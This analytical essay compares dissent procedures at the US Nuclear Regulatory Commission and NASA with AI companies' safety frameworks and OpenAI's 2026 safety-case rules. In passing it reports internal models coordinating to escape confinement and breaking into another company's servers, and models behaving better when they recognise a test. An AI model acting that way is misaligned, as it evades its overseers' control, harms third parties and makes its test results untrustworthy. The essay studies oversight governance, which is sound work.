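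A better test would plant known faults in a set of safety reports and draw all the reviewers from one pool of qualified people. Half, chosen at random, would expect the project's manager to decide their pay and whether to hire them again. The others would get their assignments by lottery and a fixed fee from a central fund. Within each half, some would see only the report and some would have full access to data and staff. People who didn't know which group each reviewer was in would then count the planted faults and false alarms each reviewer reported.

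Suppose dependent reviewers report 50% of the planted faults and independent ones 65%. Researchers would need about 170 planted faults per side to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference, or 17 reviews per side with ten faults each. They would probably need more, because some reviewers tend to find many more faults than others. At four person-months per review, as in the DeepMind case, even 34 reviews would take one person more than eleven years. Shorter exercises would take less work, but they would provide weaker evidence about reviews that depend on months of access.

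Companies can learn something at less expense from the reviews they already commission, provided that staff and outsiders don't see each other's findings until both have finished. Suppose the staff list 20 genuine faults and the outsiders 15, with 6 on both lists. The outsiders have caught 6 of the staff's 20, or 30%. If their 15 are also 30% of all the faults, there are about 50, of which 21 are on neither list. The real number is probably higher, because both groups tend to notice the same obvious faults. But the 9 faults that only the outsiders found would be a first measure of what they add, and the company could check how many of those 9 its staff had known about and left out.

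## Do written objections change decisions?

A fault stays in the product until somebody with the power to fix it acts, no matter who found it. A written objection may persuade that person to change the decision. If it doesn't, it may still lead the organisation to handle the next case differently, or show later who knew about a risk and chose to accept it. An engineer who fears for tomorrow's crew wants the decision changed, because a better procedure next year will not help that crew.

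The best-documented case is the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), with its non-concurrences on drafts and Differing Professional Opinions (DPOs) on adopted positions.

### How often NRC staff object, and how often they win

The NRC's *Response to Freedom of Information Act (FOIA) Request* (2018) gives yearly counts.

| Year | Non-concurrences | DPOs |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2014 | 12 | 3 |
| 2015 | 13 | 1 |
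| 2016 | 22 | 4 |
| 2017 | 16 | 11 |
| 2018, to the end of August | 4 | 4 |

The four full years had 82 cases, or about 20 a year, roughly twice the rate the agency reported in 2026. *Differing Views Program Improvement Project* (Harrison, 2018), an internal NRC report, says the agency makes thousands of regulatory decisions a year. If it made only 2,000, staff would have formally objected to about 1% of them. Staff settle many other disagreements in conversation, which nobody can count. Harrison concluded that the number of cases does not show whether the procedures work, because it can rise or fall for good or bad reasons.

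The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) does not seem to have tracked what share of written objections succeed. In 2000 its inspector general could not find an accurate list of past Differing Professional Opinions (DPOs). At the time, staff had to start with a less formal Differing Professional View (DPV) and could file a DPO only if they were unhappy with the answer. For the Office of the Inspector General's *Review of NRC's Differing Professional View/Differing Professional Opinion Program* (2000), auditors interviewed 27 people who had experience of filing. Only 9 believed that the agency had directly addressed their issue. Still, 18 said they would use the procedure again, some of them because they thought the issue was too important to drop.

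Managers objected to judging the procedure by whether the objectors were satisfied. In their reply to the auditors, they wrote that it was "about disclosure, not about consensus". Eighteen years later, Harrison found that the people interviewed broadly agreed that the NRC would keep both procedures even if no objection ever changed a decision. An employer can reasonably take that position, but engineers who risk a manager's displeasure usually hope to change something, and they will be less willing to object if they think they can't.

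NRC (2002) comes closest to giving a success rate. A special panel of five managers and a union representative read the files of all 47 cases since 1994 (39 DPVs and 8 DPOs), partly to find employees who deserved more recognition. The panel recommended awards for two people whose objections had changed and improved regulatory decisions, and letters of commendation for five others. It judged that another six had already received enough credit. So at least 2 of the 47 objections (4%) changed a decision, and 13 (28%) contributed something the agency valued. The 4% is a minimum because some of the other eleven may also have changed decisions. The panel did not publish a count of partial successes.

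One of the auditors' cases suggests that the choice of reviewers can matter. An employee filed a DPV, and the panel that rejected it reported to a director who disagreed with the employee. When the employee then filed a DPO, a new panel from outside that director's staff reversed the result. This is close to the comparison researchers would like to make, because the same objection went before dependent reviewers and then more independent ones. But it is only one case, and the second panel could also learn from the first one's work.

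A later survey was more encouraging. The agency received 28 DPOs between 2004 and 2014 and surveyed the 12 filers who still worked there (NRC, 2014). Of the nine who replied, seven said the process had added value to the final decision and eight said they had been treated fairly. The survey excluded filers who had left, so if those who fared badly were more likely to leave, the results make the procedure look better than it was.

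### Delay and fear of reprisal

The rules in 2000 gave an office 49 days to answer a DPV. Only one of the seven offices that the auditors examined met the deadlines, and the offices' average times ranged from 45 to 198 days. Excluding two very slow cases, DPOs took about 200 days on average. Including one of them raised the average to almost 700 days, and including both raised it to over 900. These figures imply that the 200-day average covered only about three cases. In one of the two slow cases, a panel reported in 1991 and the objector got a decision in 1994.

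The 2002 panel proposed a target of 120 days, and the NRC has adjusted its deadlines several times since. Harrison found that objectors complained mainly about whether the procedures worked, while the managers who decided the cases complained mainly about how long the cases took. The cuts of 2025 and 2026 mostly address the managers' complaint. Lutz and Cole (2025), in *Improving Nuclear Regulatory Commission Organizational Culture*, also recommended faster DPOs and more ways to settle them early, after a workshop and interviews with former NRC officials. The posts these people had held included five as commissioner and four as executive director, but only one as an engineer.

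The number of objectors who suffered for speaking up is harder to establish. In the 2000 audit, 16 of the 27 believed that some form of retaliation followed a filing. Eighteen people described 30 instances from their own experience, including bad appraisals, lost training and removal from their area of expertise. But these instances also included late decisions and panels that ignored part of an issue, which are procedural failures and not necessarily reprisals. One long-serving employee was not personally afraid but had advised a newer colleague not to file.

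Surveys of people who had filed non-concurrences had worse results than the DPO survey. Government Executive (2014) reports that 25% said supervisors or colleagues had verbally abused them afterwards, and only 32% said the agency had fully considered their views before deciding. In 2010 the inspector general confirmed that several objectors had received lower performance ratings after they filed, but could not show that the objection was the reason. Comparing their ratings with those of colleagues would help, because if a fifth of all staff get a lower rating in a typical year, about a fifth of objectors would too, even without retaliation.

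The NRC's own staff study of reprisal, released in edited form with its *Response to Freedom of Information Act (FOIA) Request* (2018) to David Lochbaum of the Union of Concerned Scientists, found that the general climate had improved. The share of staff who thought it safe to speak up rose from 45% in 1998 to 77% in 2015, though it had barely changed since 2009. About a third still believed that using the formal procedures harmed people's careers. Around 15% said they would be unwilling to use them, and most of that group gave the consequences as their reason.

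The NRC had blacked out the figures for people who had filed DPOs, but Lochbaum obtained the unredacted page of results (*NRC's Reprisal Study Reveals Safety Agency Has a Chilled Work Environment*, 2018). Every respondent to the 2016 survey reported a negative consequence, though Lochbaum conceded that there may have been only one respondent. The study's author also asked other offices and the staff union about complaints, and found that there might have been five reports of reprisal in three years. Fear of reprisal is evidently much more common than reports of it, but that fear can still keep people from speaking up.

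### An objection that the NRC was too strict

Ralph Architzel, a senior reactor engineer at the NRC, filed DPO-2008-001 on 1 October 2008. It concerned Generic Safety Issue 191, a problem shared by many American reactors. If a pipe breaks in a pressurised-water reactor, pumps have to recirculate water from the bottom of the containment building to keep the core cool. Loose insulation and other debris can clog the screens the water passes through. In 2004 the NRC told plants to analyse the danger and make changes where necessary, and most fitted new screens.

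Architzel dissented because he thought the NRC was being too cautious. In his view, the screens had dealt with the main danger, but reviewers still wanted more analysis, for instance of chemical effects and of debris that got past the screens. They were judging plants by criteria written after the plants had finished the work, and by combinations of worst cases that he considered unrealistic. He wanted the NRC to close the issue and return to individual plants later if the risk justified it.

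Eric Leeds, who directed the office whose work Architzel was challenging and would also decide the case, appointed three people to examine the objection (Leeds, 2008, *Ad Hoc Review Panel*). In March 2009 the panel concluded that the NRC should continue on its existing course, but agreed with Architzel that the process was inefficient and could concentrate on matters of little importance for safety. In May Leeds accepted the panel's conclusion but ordered staff to revise their guidance to put more weight on realistic scenarios, collect lessons from the reviews so far, and consider checking whether test results from different plants were consistent.

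Architzel appealed in June, saying among other things that he had never agreed to a summary of his concerns that described the remaining risk as insignificant. If he was right, the panel had partly answered an argument he had not made. Leeds replied that the appeal contained nothing new. Bill Borchardt, the agency's executive director, gave the final answer on 20 November in *Decision on Differing Professional Opinion Appeal* (2009). He had met Architzel, and his staff had agreed a new summary with Architzel. Borchardt saw "no compelling reason to change course", but conceded that the agency could have handled the issue much better and told Leeds to apply the lessons to this issue and similar ones.

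The first decision took 238 days, nearly twice the 120 that the 2002 panel had recommended, and the whole case took 415. The NRC's *FOIA/PA-2010-0149* (2010) lists the 23 documents, totalling 184 pages, that the agency later released, including the rules and the notes of a public meeting. The public can read the NRC's reasons for rejecting the objection and see who signed them.

The objection did not change the decision, but it produced a clear record of who was responsible for it. In December 2012 the NRC's commissioners let plants choose between several ways of resolving the issue, including one based on estimates of risk. That was closer to what Architzel had wanted, but the industry had been pressing for something similar, and nobody can say how much the DPO contributed to the change.

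### Losing the case and changing the rules

A later dispute had a similar result. After an emergency diesel generator exploded during a test at the Palo Verde plant in Arizona, the reactor's licence allowed it to run for only ten days with its one remaining generator. The NRC extended this to 21 days and then to 62. Troy Pruett, who directed the agency's oversight of reactors in that region, filed DPOs against both extensions.

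According to Lochbaum (2017), in *NRC's Decision Making*, a divided panel of four upheld the extensions but made 18 observations, many of which supported Pruett. Under the NRC's own guidance, staff were not to consider requests for more than 14 days, and they had not explained why they ignored it. In 2015 the agency had turned down a 65-day request from another plant, and the panel could see no real difference between the two cases. The panel recommended new guidance on several points.

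Lochbaum could not understand how the panel found so much wrong and still ruled against Pruett. One possible explanation is that staff can depart from guidance without making a plant unsafe. The panel reported in June 2017, months after the 62 days had run out, so even a ruling entirely in Pruett's favour could not have shut the reactor down during the repair. By the time staff can file a DPO, it may only be able to change the next decision.

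*Nuclear Regulator Downplays Safety Warnings*, an investigation by Chase and Hopkins for the Better Government Association, describes seven NRC engineers who petitioned the agency in 2016 about a fault in plants' backup power systems. They wanted it to order every plant to fix the fault at once or shut down. The NRC did not issue the order, but plants did start to deal with the fault. Exelon, a large operator, moved quickly to make changes, while the NRC gave most of the others until late 2018 to devise voluntary solutions. An internal audit found that none of the 38 public petitions filed between 2013 and 2016 had led the agency to require a safety fix.

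Companies can also object to a regulator's decisions. When NRC staff told Exelon to prove that certain safety valves would work in an accident, the company appealed to the NRC's executive director, who overturned the order. The NRC said the matter had minimal significance for safety.

Lawrence Criscione, an NRC risk analyst, took his concerns about flooding to Congress in 2012. The agency's inspector general investigated him for disclosing sensitive information, and prosecutors declined to bring charges. The U.S. Office of Special Counsel's *Despite Safety Assurances, Whistleblower Concerns About Flood Risks at Nuclear Power Plants* (2017) reports that the NRC eventually investigated the risk and found that 19 plants had failed to protect against flooding. Criscione was right that there was a problem, though the agency maintained that all plants had adequate means of coping with severe events.

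### Columbia: three requests and no demand

On 16 January 2003, foam broke off the space shuttle Columbia's fuel tank 82 seconds after launch and hit the left wing. The launch film did not show how bad the damage was, so engineers wanted pictures of the wing in orbit, which the Defense Department might be able to take. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board found that they made three separate requests. On the second day of the flight, the head of the group studying the film asked a shuttle manager in person. On the sixth day, a contractor's manager telephoned another shuttle manager. That same day, Rodney Rocha, who helped to lead the team assessing the damage, emailed a manager in his own engineering department to ask whether NASA could "petition (beg) for outside agency assistance".

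Two managers did approach the Defense Department about the pictures, and it began to look into the request. Linda Ham, who chaired the mission management team, then tried to find out who needed them, but she did not ask the team that wanted them. She found nobody who would call them a requirement, and the request was dropped.

None of the three requests became a formal demand. Rocha sent his up the engineering line rather than to the managers running the mission. The team did not know what would count as a "mandatory" need. They wanted the pictures to find out whether the damage was dangerous, but to get them they had to show that it was. Robert Lund had noticed the same reversal of the burden of proof after Challenger. Rocha wrote another email calling the refusal "bordering on irresponsible", but he did not send it.

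Without pictures, the team relied on a computer model built from tests with far smaller pieces of debris. They reported that the damage did not threaten the flight, but most of their doubts about that conclusion did not reach the mission managers. Columbia broke up on its way home on 1 February.

A formal demand might have made a difference. The board thought a rescue by another shuttle, Atlantis, would have been challenging but feasible if NASA had discovered the damage early enough. But NASA would first have had to get useful pictures, and then launch a second crew on a shuttle whose tank could also shed foam.

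The independent technical authority that the board recommended could have required pictures without the mission managers' agreement, if it had heard about the foam. The board also recommended that NASA routinely photograph every shuttle in orbit, which would have meant that nobody needed the courage to ask for pictures.

### What accident reports leave out

Columbia and Challenger are strong arguments for listening to engineers, but they are a biased sample because investigators search the files for warnings only after a disaster. Nobody opens an inquiry after a successful flight to look for engineers who wrongly predicted failure.

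Suppose engineers raise 1,000 objections, and 50 of them concern a real fault. Managers act on 100 objections, including 30 of the real ones, and reject the other 900. If one in ten real faults causes an accident when left in place, the managers have prevented three accidents that nobody will know about, and the 20 remaining faults will cause two. In both cases, investigators will find that an engineer gave a warning and a manager rejected it. The managers dealt with 60% of the real faults, and only about 2% of the objections they rejected were correct, but someone who reads only the two accident reports may conclude that rejected engineers are always right.

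This does not excuse the rejections. If another day's work on each of the 900 would have exposed the 20 real faults, NASA should have spent those 900 days to prevent two crashes. But a company can't tell from the reports alone whether its managers are unusually unresponsive to warnings or just have a lot of them to sort through. To find out, it also has to look at warnings that preceded safe outcomes.

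### Did NASA's reforms work?

NASA has had several such cases since Columbia. In June 2006 its chief engineer, Christopher Scolese, and its head of safety, Bryan O'Connor, objected in writing to launching the shuttle Discovery because more foam might break off the tank. Michael Griffin, NASA's administrator, overruled them and publicly took responsibility. Scolese and O'Connor did not appeal, because the crew could shelter on the International Space Station if the heat shield was damaged. Discovery flew in July and returned safely. The objections did not change the decision, but unlike in 1986, the head of the agency knew about them and decided himself.

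Boeing's Starliner is a less comfortable example. Its first crewed test flight took Butch Wilmore and Suni Williams to the space station in June 2024. Several thrusters failed during the approach, and for a time the capsule could not fully control its movement. NASA's engineers and managers argued for weeks about whether the astronauts could safely return in it. In August the agency decided to bring the capsule back empty, although Boeing thought it was safe for the crew. It landed without serious trouble in September, and the astronauts came home on a SpaceX capsule the following March.

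The doubters prevailed in that decision, which is what the reforms were for. But in February 2026 NASA published an investigation that was highly critical of people's conduct and classed the flight as a Type A mishap, its most serious category. Thrusters had also failed to work properly on earlier test flights, and NASA and Boeing had not fully explained those problems before they put people on board. Staff told the investigators that meetings had become heated and that managers dismissed opinions that did not fit the result they wanted. Some had stopped speaking up. Jared Isaacman, who had become administrator in December 2025, called the failures of leadership more troubling than those of the hardware. NASA had technical authorities and a written procedure for dissent throughout, but, as supporters of the third view would have predicted, these evidently did not make people feel that it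 was worth objecting.

The safe landing does not prove the doubters wrong. Even if the chance of disaster had been as high as one in 50, the capsule would have had a 98% chance of landing safely.

The dispute over Artemis II's heat shield ended with NASA deciding to fly four astronauts around the Moon with the same kind of shield that had been damaged on Artemis I. When the uncrewed Artemis I capsule returned from the Moon in 2022, its shield had lost chunks of charred material in more than 100 places. NASA concluded that gas had built up inside the material and cracked it. The agency kept the shield already attached to the Artemis II capsule and decided to change the re-entry path to reduce the problem.

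Charles Camarda, a former astronaut and an expert on heat shields, argued that NASA did not understand the damage well enough to take the risk. In January 2026 Isaacman invited Camarda and other outside experts to question the engineers. Danny Olivas, another former astronaut who had had doubts, came away reassured, but Camarda did not. NASA went ahead, and the crew launched on 1 April and landed safely nine days later. In its first inspections, NASA found much less damage to the shield than on Artemis I.

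If Camarda's view implied a 5% chance of disaster and NASA's implied 0.1%, the safe return should move someone who had thought the two views equally likely from 50% to only 51% confidence in NASA's. The condition of the shield is better evidence, because NASA had predicted that the new path would reduce the damage. Camarda was no longer on the staff, so we can't infer much from the episode about whether a current employee could have pressed the same objection as hard. But NASA answered him in detail before it decided, which it never did for the engineers who wanted pictures of Columbia.

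### How many objections would a company have to track?

A few famous cases can't establish how often objectors are right. If one objection in ten is correct, an organisation with 20 cases a year, like the NRC in the mid-2010s, would have a 12% chance of seeing no correct objections in a given year. It would need about 385 cases to estimate the rate to within three percentage points, which would take about 19 years, or more than 38 years at ten cases a year.

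The NRC will need many years to tell from its own success rate whether its 2026 reforms worked. If a new procedure doubled the share of correct objections from 10% to 20%, an organisation would need about 200 cases from before the change and 200 from after it to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

Somebody would also have to decide which objections were correct. This is hard to judge from outcomes, because a redesign can hide a real fault and a rejected warning may come to nothing by luck. A company could ask engineers who don't know how each case ended to grade the original evidence, and could test rejected warnings in the laboratory where that is cheap enough.

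Harrison recommended in 2018 that the NRC track which objections had made a positive difference. The agency could start with its old files, which probably contain a couple of hundred cases. For each case, a reader would record whether the decision changed, whether the agency revised its guidance afterwards, and whether the file shows who rejected the objection and why. In DPO-2008-001, the decision did not change, the agency may have revised its guidance afterwards, and the file shows who rejected the objection and why.

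## How AI companies' procedures compare with those of nuclear power and spaceflight

The NRC and NASA have decades of cases to learn from, while AI companies' procedures are only a few years old. METR proposed in 2023 that developers adopt written safety policies, and its *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* counts twelve companies that have done so. Outsiders know little about how these policies work in a dispute, so the comparison has to start with what the companies have written down.

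### OpenAI's safety cases for training

OpenAI published guidelines for its training runs on 28 September 2026, during a pause in training and testing its most capable models. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* says that "structured safety documentation should be required" before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. Ideally this documentation would amount to a safety case, which OpenAI calls an "aspirational north star". The company concedes that safety cases are hard to make as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of capability brings new complexity.

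*OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, a report by 卜 for the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn, describes OpenAI's safety procedure for training runs. The safety case for a run has to cover how the company keeps the model from learning to misbehave, how it confines the model and how it monitors it. Someone from another team then writes a critique that looks for flaws in the argument and separately estimates the risk, and the training team has to respond. The documents go to a group of senior leaders that includes the head of research or a vice-president, the head of safety and the chief scientist. Any one of them can stop the run. The leaders responsible for a run also answer for its safety case and for the handling of any incident, and this counts in their performance reviews.

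Some other guidelines cover what happens once training has started. If nobody acknowledges a high-priority alert in time, the run pauses automatically. The company should be ready to pause every affected run if someone finds a problem that could invalidate a safety case, such as a new security hole. It should keep tamper-proof records of what its AI agents do, and let staff apply to see the raw records of a serious incident. The board's Safety and Security Committee should be able to see the safety cases, and auditors should have enough access to check them.

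OpenAI said in September that it was putting these recommendations into practice. *Managing frontier AI risk* reports that by 18 November the company had introduced safety cases and required one review before a model moved from research to use by staff, and another before public release. Frontier training ran without live internet access, and a central system could halt a research job's output within 35 seconds of an order. It is easier to confirm that a company has installed such a system than that its leaders listen to critics. OpenAI could provide evidence that its leaders listen by publishing how many runs it has changed or delayed after a critique, which would reveal nothing technical.

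The critique is the most promising part of the procedure. Every run gets one, so nobody has to volunteer to object. The separate estimate is also useful because it would expose a gap like the one Feynman found at NASA between engineers' and managers' estimates of risk. Colleagues might dismiss an appointed critic as a devil's advocate, but that is harder when the critic has to state how large they actually believe the risk is. How well the critique works depends largely on who chooses the critic and whether the critic hopes to join the training team.

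The performance reviews rely on incentives, and they could backfire. A leader who gets a bad review after any incident has a reason to call the next one minor. It would be better to judge leaders on the quality of the safety case and their response to the incident, including how quickly they told others.

### What a veto is worth

Suppose each of three leaders would stop a dangerous run half the time. If they judged independently, at least one would stop it 87.5% of the time. But they all read the same documents, and OpenAI's safety and research teams answer to the same leader. If the three always agreed, they would stop it only 50% of the time. Vetoes also stop sound runs. If each leader wrongly objected to one in ten, three independent leaders would block 27% of them.

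*On OpenAI's Preparedness Framework*, a commentary on an earlier version of the company's rules, proposed requiring four groups to approve any risky deployment. It argued that this would have prevented the Challenger launch, because the engineers could advise but had no veto. The engineers did lack a veto, but Thiokol as a company had something close to one, and its managers, including Robert Lund, gave it up under pressure. To stop the launch, the engineers would have needed a veto that their managers could not take back. OpenAI has given its vetoes to senior leaders, who are closer to Lund's position than to that of the engineer Roger Boisjoly.

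A veto can also affect who gets the job, because a chief executive who has to give the head of safety the power to stop a run may prefer a candidate who is unlikely to use it. A stubborn adviser without a veto might then do more good than an agreeable one with it. The company could reduce this risk by giving the board a say in appointing and dismissing anyone who holds a veto.

### Who advises and who decides on releases

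OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, dated April 2025, sets out the company's rules for releasing models. The Safety Advisory Group, made up of leaders from across the company, recommends the safeguards that a powerful new model needs. OpenAI's leadership can accept or reject the recommendation, and the Safety and Security Committee oversees the decision. The framework also commits OpenAI to documenting the group's reasoning. Employees can ask for a summary of the test results and the recommendation, with some limits for sensitive information.

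This gives staff a record of the advice. To record a rejection, leaders would also have to sign their reasons for refusing the advice. The rules may change anyway. Constantin (2026) reported in August that OpenAI was revising the framework, in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*.

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which the company wrote in May 2026 to comply with Californian and European rules, comes closer to a recorded decision. It says that OpenAI documents why it considers a model's risks acceptable, including "reasonably foreseeable conditions under which the justification may no longer hold". These conditions are equivalent to those for reopening a rejected objection. If OpenAI states them precisely, an engineer who later sees one of them met can point to the company's own document.

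The same framework leaves OpenAI a lot of discretion. The justification takes account of the Safety Advisory Group's recommendations and of outside experts "as available and appropriate". The framework covers models OpenAI has released but only some of those it uses internally, although the models that broke into Hugging Face were internal. The September guidelines partly close that gap because they apply during training.

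The framework lists employee escalation among the ways to detect a safety incident, along with automated monitoring, complaints from users and the press. Response teams then investigate to find the root cause. This process works better for an employee who has seen a model do something alarming than for one who, like Boisjoly in 1985, is only predicting trouble.

The Safety and Security Committee belongs to the board of the OpenAI Foundation, the non-profit that controls the company. Since OpenAI restructured in October 2025, the committee has had the power to halt a release. It also sees important changes to the governance framework. OpenAI must publish these changes, with its reasons, within 30 days.

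The committee's responsibilities may begin long before a release. Not For Private Gain (2026), a coalition critical of the restructuring, points out that OpenAI's employees made many safety decisions in the Hugging Face affair, including how to test a model of unknown ability, how to supervise it, what to do when they found models coordinating to escape confinement, and how soon to resume training. State attorneys general had secured commitments from OpenAI about these kinds of decisions, and the coalition argues that the non-profit must be accountable for them.

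If that is right, the committee needs to hear about disagreements while staff are still making such decisions. A committee that relies on management's summaries may be no better informed than Jesse Moore, who was shown a single chart on the O-rings. NASA's rule of telling two levels of management about a formal dissent would be easy to copy. OpenAI could automatically send the committee any critique that put the risk well above the training team's estimate.

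### Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft

The 2025 version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy gave one executive, the Responsible Scaling Officer, the job of making sure that the company followed it. The officer and the chief executive decided together whether a model's safeguards were adequate, based on written reports and comments from internal teams. Staff could report possible breaches to the officer anonymously, and the company promised to protect them from retaliation. It also promised not to use non-disparagement agreements to discourage people from raising safety concerns publicly.

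A channel for reporting policy breaches doesn't cover every serious doubt, because an employee may believe that the company has fully followed its policy and that the model is still dangerous. At the NRC, someone could refuse to concur with a draft without alleging that anyone had broken a rule.

Anthropic also plans to check a representative sample of the data and rewards it uses in the later stages of training. It will look for egregious conflicts with Claude's constitution, the document that describes how the company wants Claude to behave, and will concentrate on conflicts that Claude itself can detect. An AI reviewer can read far more than a person, but it may share the faults of the model whose training data it is checking.

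In 2025, Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework required a company governance body to find the safety case adequate before the general release of a model with certain dangerous capabilities, so the reviewers could block a release. But the framework mainly covered release decisions, and an engineer with a doubt would have had to rely on Google's ordinary reporting channels or on the anonymous channel that California's SB 53 now requires.

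Under Microsoft's framework of February 2025, executives decided on deployment after receiving an assessment of the model's risks and a written recommendation. Internal audit and the board oversaw the arrangement. Employees could raise concerns, anonymously if they wished, about the framework or the company's handling of AI more generally, a broader scope than that of Anthropic's channel for breaches. None of the three policies, in their 2025 versions, gave employees the right to a written evaluation of their objection, which the NRC had given its own employees.

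### How the frameworks score

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) used 65 weighted criteria to compare twelve companies' policies with established practice in fields such as aviation and nuclear power. Overall scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. A company that combined the best practices found among the twelve would have scored 54%.

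The difference was largest for governance, which covers who makes decisions, who challenges them and who checks the result. The median score there was 20%, but a company that matched the best of its competitors on every point would have scored 75%. This weakens the argument that nobody yet knows how to govern better. Appointing a risk officer, for example, requires no breakthrough in AI research, but only Anthropic described such a post in detail, for which it scored 75%. Microsoft, Cohere and G42 scored 25% for mentioning something similar, and the median was zero. Seven of the twelve companies scored zero on internal audit.

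Risk culture was part of the governance score, but documents are a poor guide to it. The NRC had detailed written protections for objectors, yet about a third of its staff thought using them harmed people's careers. Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that they scored written commitments, which may not match practice, and that they assessed whether a commitment was present, not how good it was. The scores also predate OpenAI's documents of May and September 2026.

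The wording of a policy has started to matter in law. As Stelling and colleagues note, California can fine a large developer up to $1 million for each violation of its own framework. For a company at the $500 million revenue threshold where these rules begin to apply, that maximum is 0.2% of annual revenue. A promise that the company "may consider" a pause is hard to violate, so the law could encourage companies to make their promises vaguer.

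### Auditors inside the company

Jonas Schuett, a researcher on AI governance, argued in 2023 that leading AI developers need an internal audit team like those in banks. The team would be independent of senior management and report directly to the board. It would check whether the company's risk management works, give the board a more accurate picture of the risks and receive reports from whistleblowers. Schuett warned that such a team would slow things down and that management might capture it.

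In 2020, Inioluwa Deborah Raji and colleagues proposed a process for internal auditors to examine a particular AI system before launch. The auditors would define the audit's scope, map the people and systems involved, collect the documents, test the system and weigh the findings, leaving a record at each stage.

OpenAI's critic examines one safety case, whereas an audit team could review twenty old cases and ask how often the critic changed anything, whether the leaders gave reasons when they overrode a critique, and whether engineers on the team had doubts that never reached the critic. Auditors could also look for patterns across cases. If the critics' estimates moved closer to the training team's every quarter, the models might be getting safer, or the critics might be learning what their colleagues wanted to hear.

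### Who reviews, who decides and who is told

Set beside the older procedures, OpenAI's rules look strong on review but weak on who outside the company finds out.

| Procedure | Who reviews | Who has the last word | Who sees the reasons |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI training runs, 2026 guidelines | A critic from another team, then senior leaders | Any one of those leaders can stop the run | The leaders, the board committee and auditors |
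| OpenAI releases, 2025 framework | The Safety Advisory Group | OpenAI's leadership, with oversight by the board committee | The board committee, and staff who ask for a summary |
| NRC Differing Professional Opinions, 2023 rules | A panel, normally of three people | Normally the head of the office under challenge, subject to appeal | The objector and other staff, and the public if managers release the file |
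| British nuclear sites | A safety committee with at least one independent member | The operator, but the regulator can stop the work | The regulator, if the operator intends to reject advice |
| NASA waivers of technical requirements | A technical authority outside the project | The project manager and the technical authority must both agree | Project and engineering management |

As written, OpenAI's rule for training runs is stricter than the NRC's, because one sceptical leader can stop the work even if the others want to continue. But NASA's technical authorities are more independent, because their funding comes from outside the project, while OpenAI's critic and leaders all work for a company whose value depends partly on the next model.

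OpenAI also has no equivalent of the British regulator, which learns of a refusal in time to stop the work. OpenAI's embedded assessors do not have the power to stop work.

### Should an AI company run like a nuclear plant?

David Robinson led transparency work on OpenAI's safety team and, according to The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026), wrote the safety reports for 12 launches. He resigned in October 2026 after three and a half years and explained why in The Atlantic. *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) summarises his essay. Robinson called his former colleagues smart and hard-working, but said the company was moving too quickly from one launch to the next to take the care that was needed. "AI companies don't know how – but other people do," he wrote, and he wanted them to learn from nuclear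 power plants, which use layers of backup and slow, careful planning so that one person's mistake cannot cause a disaster.

Robinson mainly criticised what OpenAI calls iterative deployment, which means releasing a system, looking for problems and improving the safeguards. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026) quotes him as saying that it "guarantees periodic failures", and that their scale is growing as the systems become more capable. His concern can apply even if failures become less frequent, because halving their number while tripling the damage from each one still raises the expected damage by half.

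OpenAI had defended its approach in July in *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026), which describes limited internal use of a model built for long tasks. The model failed in ways that the company's tests had not covered. OpenAI paused access, wrote new tests and added monitoring before restoring limited use, and concluded that the experience supported iterative deployment. After Robinson resigned, a spokesperson said the company was tightening security, working more with outside testers and making sure that its models did not become more capable than it could safely manage.

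OpenAI is right that a small trial can expose faults that nobody thought to test for. Nuclear operators also use trials, bringing a new reactor up to full power in stages. The two sides differ over what a company has to show before each step, and over whether the worst failure at that step would be recoverable. A trial with a few employees is a good way to discover that a model ignores instructions, but a bad way to discover that it can break into other companies' computers.

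The nuclear industry is also a less straightforward model than Robinson suggests. Stelling and colleagues point out that older industries developed their safety practices gradually, by learning from accidents, so the care he admires is partly a product of trial and error. AI companies can learn from those accidents without repeating them, provided the lessons apply. But Robinson blamed OpenAI's culture more than any missing rule, and the NRC's experience suggests that nuclear-style rules might not make people less afraid to speak. Much of the evidence on formal dissent in the nuclear field comes from NRC staff, who regulate plants rather than run them.

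### Nobody agrees on what counts as failure

Critics of the comparison argue that a reactor has a known purpose and known ways of failing. The NRC's benchmark for serious damage to a reactor core is less than once in 10,000 years of operation, and engineers can estimate whether a plant meets it by combining the chances that pumps, valves and operators will fail. Nobody can do the same calculation for a large AI model. All twelve companies in Stelling and colleagues' study scored below 25% on defining how much risk they would tolerate, and many relied on words such as "severe" and "acceptable".

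*Safety Cases Have an Agent Foundations Problem* (Long, 2026) explains why the methods are hard to transfer to AI. A safety engineer first draws a boundary between the system and its environment, then states the conditions in which people will use it, usually considering only its intended use. Long argues that applying these methods to highly capable AI immediately raises unanswered scientific questions. The Hugging Face affair illustrates the difficulty of drawing the boundary. An engineer who had drawn it around OpenAI's test environment would have left out another company's servers, where the damage occurred.

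A model may also recognise a test and behave better than it otherwise would, whereas an O-ring behaves the same way whether or not anyone is testing it. In its September guidelines, OpenAI asks staff to look for this behaviour. Unless they can rule it out, a long record of good test results is weaker evidence of reliability for a model than for an O-ring.

These are serious objections to the idea that an AI safety case can end in a trustworthy number, but they apply less to procedures for dissent, which exist because people disagree about what the evidence means. Ralph Architzel and the NRC disagreed about which criteria to apply to reactor screens, and the agency still had to answer him in writing. The less certain the criteria are, the more useful it is to know who doubted them and why. Even without a theory of intelligence, a company can also agree in advance that some events count as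 failures, such as a model entering another company's systems.

### Speed and secrecy

AI companies release products faster than the NRC used to settle disputes. Robinson's 12 launches in three and a half years average about one every 15 weeks, and OpenAI also had other releases. A DPO could take almost twice that long under the NRC's 2023 timetable, but the agency has since set much shorter targets, and NASA has a quick procedure for emergencies. A training run is also easier to interrupt than a shuttle flight, because pausing one for three days to answer an objection loses the company time and money but doesn't strand a crew in orbit.

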